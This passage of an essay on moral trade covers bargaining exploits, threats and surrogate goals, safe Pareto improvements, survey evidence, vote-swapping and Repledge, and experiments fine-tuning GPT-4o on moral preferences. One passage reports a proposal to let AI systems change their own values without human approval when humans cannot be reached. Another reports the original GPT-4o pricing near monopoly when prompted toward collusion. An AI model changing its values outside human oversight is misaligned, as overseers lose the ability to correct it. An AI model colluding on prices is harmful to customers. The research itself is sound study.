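An agent can also profit from other people's values without threatening anyone. Ord imagines a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless because someone else will pay for the damage. He accepts that such incentives could destroy a significant part of the value of moral trade in some areas. But he doesn't think they would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed that the offers were doing harm.

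This reply depends on people noticing the harm. Suppose Victoria's offers lead ten people to give up meat, but news of them leads twelve vegetarians to start eating it. She should stop, since she cares about the animals no matter who eats them. But the twelve will claim they have always eaten meat, so she may see only ten successes. If she later pays some of the twelve to stop, she may count those as successes too. Ending the offers would also end the honest trades, and it wouldn't help Bob, who made no offer.

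MacAskill's summary of the Forethought essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* mentions groups that could change their own values so that they produce things others consider bad unless the others pay. Such a group would sincerely want to do what it threatens. To recognise the extortion, its target would have to ask why the group came to have those values, as well as what it would do now if it had nothing to gain.

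Agents can also gain by lying when they build a joint objective from the values they report. Suppose the deep ecologists and animal welfarists are evenly matched and build a machine that adds up their reported utilities with equal weights. If the welfarists multiply their reported utilities by *m*, the effect is the same as giving them *m* times the ecologists' weight. On the same frontier as before, the machine then gives them 50*m*, or 100 if *m* is above 2.

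| Factor by which the welfarists exaggerate | Welfarists really get | Ecologists really get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 50 | 75 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 64 |
| 1.4 | 70 | 51 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |

If the welfarists exaggerate by a factor of 1.4, the ecologists do only slightly better than the 50 they expect from fighting. If the welfarists exaggerate much more, the ecologists should abandon the machine if they still can. If the ecologists exaggerate by the same factor as the welfarists, the result goes back to 50 and 75, so each side has a reason to exaggerate more than the other.

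The designers could require both sides to report their utilities on a scale from 0 for defeat to 100 for victory. The welfarists could then no longer multiply all their utilities, but they could still lie about outcomes between defeat and victory. If they halved their reported utility for every outcome worth less than 80 to them, the machine would give them 80 and the ecologists 36.

### Refusing every threat

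Alice threatens Bob because he might pay. If she knows he will never pay, she can expect only to lose $2,000 by committing herself to a threat, so she has no reason to make one. But if she misjudges him or has already committed herself, the animals suffer and his refusal saves only his money. Bob also has to decide what counts as a threat. If he refuses every deal that leaves him worse off than if the other party had never existed, he will also refuse honest deals like Christopher's.

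A policy of refusing is a commitment, and two sides can make incompatible commitments. In a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource. Checking what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers the clash.

Suppose the resource is worth 100, and each AI gets 50 if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. An AI that thinks the other will lock in with probability *p* should lock in too if

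60(1 − *p*) > 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*)

An agent does better by locking in when *p*, the probability that the other locks in, is below 0.2. If each locks in 20% of the time, they fight 4% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 48 instead of 50. A fight is much more likely if they misjudge each other. If each thinks the other has a 10% chance of locking in, both lock in and they are certain to fight.

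Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if it found that the other's was incompatible. But an opponent who saw that promise would have a reason to demand more, so each might prefer a demand it couldn't withdraw. Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes accepting unfair offers would make fights less frequent, but it wouldn't rule them out between sides that disagree about fairness.

### Giving threats a harmless target

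A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses, Bob isn't harmed. If the advertisements would have cost him $500 in sales and the agent refuses 70% of such threats, he saves $350 on average each time Alice switches to the harmless threat.

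Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal takes nothing from Alice, so she has no reason to resist it. But if both threats work equally well, she also has no reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against his business. If Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, though, his agent will refuse real threats more often than he would have wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers another approach, in which the harmless threat works just as well even if it is slightly easier for Alice to carry out.

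Alice also has to believe that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this in 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning a model on examples worked much better than instructing it to adopt the goal, and so did a three-step procedure with a separate prompt for each step. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal. If it does, the model writes the equivalent ordinary threat, then responds to that threat without mentioning surrogate goals. Keeping the steps separate matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in to it. This procedure also had the fewest unwanted effects on the models' behavior in other situations.

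Even a perfect surrogate goal leaves Alice as likely as before to drive Bob out of the market. If people who care about animals used one, it could prevent the cruelty caused by carrying out threats, but those people would still lose resources to anyone willing to threaten them.

The timing may matter too. If Bob decides how stubbornly his agent will bargain after he has arranged for threats to be harmless, he has little reason to make it less stubborn, and Alice may do better by ignoring the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks it may be important to adopt the goal first, so that an agent that already cares about the burned money decides how hard to bargain.

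### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other. By default, the commissions will use armies, so if both demand the desert, there will be a devastating war.

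The two countries could instead forbid their commissions from raising armies and tell them to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The table gives the real value of each outcome to each country, with Aliceland's first.

| What the commissions choose | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
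| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions count a clash as −3 with or without armies, so they should make the same choices in both cases. The only difference is that without armies, a clash actually gives each country 1. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for instance, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so there is a one in sixteen chance that both do. With armies that would mean war, so removing them raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

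The countries don't need to know these odds to see that they gain. Ordinary agreements, by contrast, can fail when two sides disagree about what would happen without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the example of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve. If both expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves. Players may also claim to expect this when they don't. A safe improvement makes both better off whatever they expect, so they don't have to reveal what they expect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also find that safe improvements exist in many more randomly generated games if the players can promise each other payments.

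Both countries should accept the change if they believe the commissions will play the two games alike and if neither country can exploit the other's restraint. If only Aliceland gave up its army, Bobbesia could invade, gaining 5 while Aliceland lost 5. Each country's instructions must therefore apply only if the other gives matching ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other's code can make this an equilibrium, as long as the original game would give each country at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

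Aliceland could still cheat by secretly telling its commission that a clash between leaders is worth 1. Its commission would then always demand the desert. If Bobbesia's commission came to expect this, it would give way to avoid a clash, which it counts as −3, and Aliceland would get 2 while Bobbesia got 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. One way to meet this condition is for each side to demand what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part. But to check that the other side is doing this, each has to know what the other would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

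*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds safe improvements from programs that renegotiate when their original demands lead to a bad result. In the Center's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they keep the same demands, but if those clash, both try to take control without the device.

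According to the Center, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose such a program for itself. They made assumptions about how agents that refuse to renegotiate would behave, and they assumed that the agents commit independently of each other. The Center is still studying what happens when one agent commits first. If the conditions don't hold, two agents may insist on different safe improvements, which creates a new bargaining problem. A safe improvement also doesn't make the original bargain fairer, since a country that would have given up the desert to avoid a war still gives it up.

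The Center also worries that AI developers could rule out these methods by accident. A developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval, to avoid losing control of it. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, that rule would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't check with humans. The system's opponents would still need evidence that it had really adopted the goal, and no human would be there to provide it.

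## Do people and AI systems compromise in practice?

In Ord's hypothetical example, Rebecca and Christopher agreed to the onlooker's suggestion. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc put nearly the same suggestion to about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. He presented the results as an early draft in January 2025.

### How many people say yes

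In Pelc's first experiment, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and that someone else was about to give $100 to the opposite cause. In the scenario, a friend suggested that both of them give to a charity they liked instead, such as a children's hospital or an animal shelter. Half the participants considered Democratic and Republican causes, and 86% of them accepted the deal. The other half considered organisations for and against abortion rights, and 73% accepted.

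Pelc then tried to make the deal less appealing. He ran the second experiment in the first four days of November, just before the election, and included only the 2,139 people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. The money would go to the parties themselves or to public park conservation, which he chose because he expected fewer people to feel strongly about it. About 83% still accepted.

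Nobody in either experiment had real money to give or a promise to keep. Some of those who accepted may have given up nothing. Someone who would rather fund a children's hospital than a political party should give to the hospital whatever Taylor does, so for them *c* is negative and there is no dilemma to solve. Participants were told to imagine giving to a political cause but weren't asked whether they ever would. Strong partisans' answers are therefore better evidence, since strong partisans are more likely to be giving up something they want. In the second experiment, they accepted less often than moderates, but most still accepted.

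| Participant | Accepted with a moderate opponent | Accepted with a strongly committed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate partisan | 89% | 87% |
| Strong partisan | 77% | 79% |

The opponent's commitment made almost no difference to how attractive people found the deal. Pelc had expected a committed opponent to make the deal more attractive, because stopping that person's donation would seem like a bigger win. He also thought people might avoid dealing with one out of dislike, and he suggests that the two effects may have cancelled out.

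His own formula offers a simpler explanation. Each dollar for a participant's own party is worth *γ*, each dollar for the other party −*γ*, and each dollar for parks *α*. If both people give $100 to their parties, the gifts cancel and the participant gets 0. If both give $100 to parks, the participant gets 200*α*, however large *γ* is. Stronger feelings therefore don't change the value of the deal, but they increase the gain from breaking it, which is 100(*γ* − *α*). The opponent's feelings affect how tempted the opponent is to cheat, but not the participant's payoffs. So under this formula, people have no reason to prefer a committed opponent and some reason to trust one less.

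### What holds people back

Pelc asked everyone in the first experiment, including those who accepted, what might make them think twice.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
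| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common single concern on both issues, and Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones. This is clearer for parties than for abortion. In the abortion version, 29% of people chose one of the two objections of principle, more than the 23% who chose distrust. Dislike of the other side wasn't on the list of concerns, so the only evidence about it is indirect, from varying the opponent's commitment.

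Pelc also found that people were significantly less likely to accept a moral trade if they had first read a short explanation of logrolling, a similar practice in which members of Congress vote for each other's bills. He had predicted that the explanation would make moral trade seem normal. He suggests that it instead reminded people of their reservations about bargaining over principles, much as judging taboo trade-offs hardened the student activists in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment. Alternatively, people may just dislike how Congress does business.

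The effect appeared among people who mostly judged actions by rules. It did not appear among the smaller group who mostly judged them by results, but the estimate for that group is so uncertain that the effect could have been just as large. People who judged by results were only slightly more likely to accept in the first experiment, and no more likely in the second. Religion mattered more in the second experiment. Atheists were more willing to trade than believers, and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them.

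In the second experiment, Pelc tested whether making a deal would also soften people's feelings about their opponents. He asked participants whether they thought the other party had some valid points, and whether they would like to do a paid online task with someone like their opponent. Half answered before considering the trade, and half answered afterwards, when they had learned that the opponent had agreed. The second group was slightly warmer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

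Pelc is more hopeful in the undated abstract of *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, which seems to describe a later version of the same work. He writes that trading may itself reduce polarisation by making people more tolerant. The abstract mentions the same two experiments and gives no figures for this claim, so the draft's more cautious conclusion is safer. An imaginary deal with a stranger is also a weak test, since two people who watched each other keep a real agreement for several years might come to feel quite differently.

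### Swapping votes

Some Americans have made trades like this with real votes. Before the 2000 presidential election, polls showed George W. Bush and Al Gore nearly tied. Some voters' first choice was the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, but they preferred Gore to Bush. In a close state, a vote for Nader could help Bush, because nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first. Nader's supporters also hoped he would win 5% of the national vote, which would qualify his party for federal funding.

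In the 2000 US presidential election, a Nader supporter in Florida could agree to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Massachusetts, where Gore was sure to win, voted for Nader. Nader's national total would stay the same, and Gore would gain a vote where it might matter. On 26 October, William Cody opened a website, voteswap2000.com, to introduce such voters to each other by email. Judge Raymond Fisher records in *Porter v. Bowen* (2007) that it matched 5,041 people.

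The website told users that the deal was "just a friendly agreement", and nobody knows how many of them kept their word, because the ballot is secret. But the payoffs make the deal less likely to collapse than it seems.

To see why, suppose the Florida voter values any vote for Nader at 1 and a Florida vote for Gore at 0.6. The Massachusetts voter values a Florida vote for Gore at 1 and a Massachusetts vote for Gore at 0.01, and doesn't care how many votes Nader gets.

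| | Nader supporter in Florida | Gore supporter in Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| They don't swap | 1 | 0.01 |
| Both keep the deal | 1.6 | 1 |
| Only the Nader supporter cheats | 2 | 0 |
| Only the Gore supporter cheats | 0.6 | 1.01 |

This deal is a prisoner's dilemma, but it needs little trust. Although the Gore supporter could do real harm by cheating, she would gain only 0.01, so even a slight dislike of lying would be enough to stop her. The Nader supporter is more tempted, but if he cheats, she loses only a vote that was almost worthless. She should accept if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that he will keep his word.

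These numbers hold only if the Gore supporter really lives in Massachusetts. Fisher points out that users could have lied about where they lived or how they meant to vote, or used several email addresses to trade one vote many times. He found no evidence that anyone had done so in the few days the site was running.

Legal threats stopped the vote swaps before mistrust could. On 30 October, California's Secretary of State, Bill Jones, wrote to the site's owners that they were engaged in criminal activity and could be prosecuted. They immediately shut down the matching system, and the owners of a similar site, votexchange2000.com, did the same when they heard. Officials in Oregon and Minnesota also considered vote-swapping illegal, while those in Maine, Michigan and Nebraska did not.

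The owners and two would-be users sued, and in August 2007 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Jones had violated the First Amendment. Fisher's opinion distinguishes swapping votes from selling them, because a seller makes a private profit while a swapper can gain only a slightly better chance of the political result they want. California had a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but it hadn't shown that it needed to close the matching systems completely. The owners had suggested alternatives such as stronger warnings and identity checks. Jones didn't have to pay damages, because the law had been unclear in 2000. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Petition for Rehearing En Banc* reports that the full court declined to rehear the case in March 2008, with some judges dissenting.

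Vote-swapping sites also operated in the 2004 election, and Ord says such sites let thousands of people post offers and find partners. So people will make moral trades with strangers when a deal requires little of them and someone makes it easy to arrange. But Gore and Nader supporters shared an interest in defeating Bush, whose supporters stood to lose if the swaps worked. Because the two groups were not each other's main opponents, their swaps are weaker evidence about whether people will compromise with those they most disagree with.

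### Cancelling donations

Eric Zolt, a tax law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped found Repledge before the 2012 presidential election to try to arrange deals between supporters of opposing candidates. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) quotes him calling it "Match.com for political opposites". Supporters of each candidate would pledge money and name a charity. Repledge would cancel equal amounts from the two sides, send that money to the charities, and pass the remainder to the candidate whose supporters had pledged more.

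A later version, Repledge, shows how this differs from a private promise. In an example from *AO 2015-08* (2015), a Federal Election Commission advisory opinion, ten people each pledge $100 to Candidate X and twenty people each pledge $20 to Candidate Y, for totals of $1,000 and $400. Repledge sends $400 from each side to charity, so charities get $800, X gets $600 and Y gets nothing. X's lead is $600, the same as it would have been without Repledge.

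Members couldn't back out after seeing what the other side had done. They would enter their card details during a one- or two-week drive, and the payment company would place a hold on the money. Repledge would publish the totals so that people could check the sums.

If only the gap between the two campaigns matters, this design also removes the prisoner's dilemma, because donors do at least as well by pledging as by giving directly to a candidate. Suppose another supporter of Y has $100. She cuts X's lead by $100 whether she gives it to Y or pledges it through Repledge, where it cancels $100 pledged to X. But pledging also sends an extra $200 to charity. A supporter of X who pledges another $100 adds $100 to X's lead, just as he would by giving directly.

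Repledge would have solved the problem of factual trust but not counterfactual trust, because its design can't check whether people would have given to a candidate without it. Suppose a supporter of Y was going to give $100 to a food bank. He could pledge it to Y and name the food bank as his charity. As long as X has more pledges, the food bank still gets his $100, but X loses $100 and Y loses nothing. This costs him nothing extra and gives X's supporters a good reason to leave.

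Repledge's founders took the site down before anyone could trade, so it never tested whether people would compromise this way. Because political donations have to follow federal rules, Repledge had asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in March 2012 whether the plan was legal. The FEC's *AO 2012-08* (2012) lists three draft opinions and shows that the commissioners failed to agree on one that May. Ord reports that they split three to three, and presumes that the founders closed the site because of the unsettled legal questions.

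In November 2015, shortly after Ord's article appeared, the Commission approved Repledge's plan for the 2016 election, but Pelc says the experiment never ran because there wasn't enough money. The founder had estimated that running the platform in 2012 would cost $2 million, mostly to set up card payments. Under the approved plan, Repledge expected to charge a fee of about 1%, so it would have had to process $200 million in pledges to recover $2 million. That is a large sum for a site that nobody had used.

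### Why such schemes are rare

Legal risk explains part of this history, since it closed the vote-swapping sites in 2000 and delayed Repledge for more than three years. But Ord knew of nothing to stop someone from setting up a similar site for causes other than elections, such as gun rights and gun control. He suggested that donors who disagree about which charity is more effective could each state a rate, such as cancelling each dollar of their own against 80 cents from the other side. If law were the main obstacle, we might expect to see more sites of this kind.

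Pelc's surveys suggest that most people don't find the idea repellent. He notes that people with strong views are the most likely to donate but the least likely to accept a deal. Even so, 78% of the strong partisans in his second experiment said yes to one. If even a small fraction of people like them meant it, a site would have plenty of customers. The more serious problem may be that somebody has to build the site, persuade both sides to join at about the same time, and pay for it while it is too small to be useful. Most of the benefit goes to charities and donors, not to the person who takes that risk.

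Polarisation may also leave people with less to trade. Pelc imagines a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. The vegetarian doesn't mind which software she uses, and the campaigner doesn't much mind what he eats, so each can give up something minor for a year in return for something they care about. Such trades depend on people having strong views about different things. As more issues divide people by party, a Democrat and a Republican have more trouble finding an issue that matters to only one of them, or a charity that both like. Some issues were still not strongly tied to party in 2024. To choose his charities, Pelc searched a national survey for the issues least connected with party, and found public health, animal welfare and conservation.

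Moral trade seems more common among legislators and governments. Ord says that independent senators who hold the balance of power commonly support several government bills in return for one policy they care about. Legislators have an advantage over voters on a website because they usually vote in public and will need each other's votes again.

Countries also trade money for policies. In 1987, the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 similar deals since then. He also cites Norway, which pays to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Both countries may value the rainforest, but Brazil has more urgent uses for the money it could make by clearing land. If payments depend on how much forest survives, Norway can check that Brazil is keeping its side of the deal, though it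 still can't be sure how much Brazil would have cleared without the money.

How common moral trade is also depends on how it is defined. Suppose a Jewish employee works at Christmas so that a Christian colleague can have the day off, and the Christian covers a shift on the Sabbath in return. Ord's definition seems to include this, since the trade depends on a difference in their religious duties. Pelc excludes it because neither colleague minds how the other worships. He reserves the term for cases where each side would rather the other shared its values.

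By his standard, some ordinary trade agreements contain moral trades. A rich country may offer access to its market if a poorer one adopts higher labour or environmental standards. Critics say such clauses just protect the rich country's industries from cheaper competitors. Pelc accepts that this is sometimes true but thinks some clauses reflect real moral concern. The poorer country may not be able to tell which motive is behind a clause. This matters because a government that cares about foreign workers might accept other ways of helping them, while one protecting its own factories would not.

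### Training language models on moral preferences

Researchers can give AI systems something like new moral preferences and see what happens, which they can't do with people. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to act like Alger and Weibull's homo moralis, which also gives weight to what it would get if everyone acted as it does.

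They didn't ask people to rate the model's answers, as developers often do. Instead, they worked out which strategy each utility function recommends in some simple games, and trained the model on those strategies and the reasoning behind them. They studied three games:

- In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses first, and the other sees that choice before replying.
- In a trust game, one player can invest money, which then grows, and the other either returns some of it or keeps it all.
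- In an ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the other can reject it, which leaves both with almost nothing.

Playing in sequence helps to separate moral preferences from self-interest. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher play this way, with *c* at 0.7 and *b* at 1.3. A selfish Rebecca might cooperate when she moves first if her gift makes Christopher at least 54 percentage points more likely to give. When she moves second, she gains nothing by cooperating, so she never does. As homo moralis, she also considers what would happen if both of them followed her policy. She gives up *c* by returning a gift when she moves second, but she would gain *b* when she moved first if Christopher did the same. If she is equally likely to have either role and gives when she moves first, she also returns a gift once *kb* is at least *c*, which again gives a threshold of 0.54.

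Lu and colleagues found that the original GPT-4o cooperated more than it would have if it were following its own payoffs, and its behavior changed little when those payoffs changed. The trained versions behaved more consistently and more in line with the preferences they had learned. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't surprising because the test resembles the training, so they also tried the models on two quite different problems.

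In one experiment, Lu and colleagues asked two trained models, one self-interested and one moral, about self-driving cars that must sacrifice some people to save others. Both said that a car should save as many lives as possible. The self-interested model was less willing to buy such a car if family members would be at risk, while the moral model gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself. The purchases were imaginary and a language model doesn't ride in cars, so these answers don't show whether a model would accept a real loss for the sake of a principle.

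In the other problem, the models repeatedly set prices for two competing firms, and Lu and colleagues compared the results with the Nash equilibrium price.

| Model | Price when the prompt hinted at collusion | Price when the prompt stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to a monopoly price | Slightly above the Nash price |
| Self-interested version | Moderately above the Nash price | At the Nash price |
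| Homo moralis version | Above the Nash price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the Nash price |

The moral model charged the least in both conditions, but it isn't obvious that homo moralis would. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 12 − 2*p* + *q* units when its own price is *p* and its rival's is *q*. Two selfish firms both charge 4 and earn 32 each, but each would earn 36 if both charged 6. A firm that considers what it would earn if both acted alike therefore has a reason to charge more. If both firms have a degree of morality *k*, they charge 12/(3 − *k*), which rises from 4 when *k* is 0 to the monopoly price of 6 when *k* is 1.

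If the firms' payoffs are just their profits, homo moralis should collude more than a selfish firm, but the trained model colluded less, so a partner who relied on the formula would have predicted its prices badly. The model may have learned a broader idea of moral behaviour that includes being fair to customers. That would be good for customers, but it would also mean that training a model on a precise utility function in a few games doesn't guarantee that it will follow that function elsewhere.

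The pricing game also shows why more cooperation isn't always better. When the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, both firms benefited at their customers' expense.

None of these experiments involved agents with opposed moral aims. The models played for points or profits, and a homo moralis agent gives no direct weight to another agent's values. The closest test is Stastny and colleagues' work on learning agents with different standards of fairness. Those agents often failed to cooperate. Other studies that Lu and colleagues cite suggest that language models may be poor at protecting their own side's interests. In one, models acting as buyers tended to overpay when they negotiated. If an agent concedes too much by mistake, the result may look like a compromise, but its side could end up worse off than with no deal.

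Prices depended on the prompt as well as the training. All three models charged more when the prompt hinted at collusion, with the largest increase for the original GPT-4o and the smallest for the moral version. Someone making an agreement with such an agent would therefore need to know both its instructions and its preferences.
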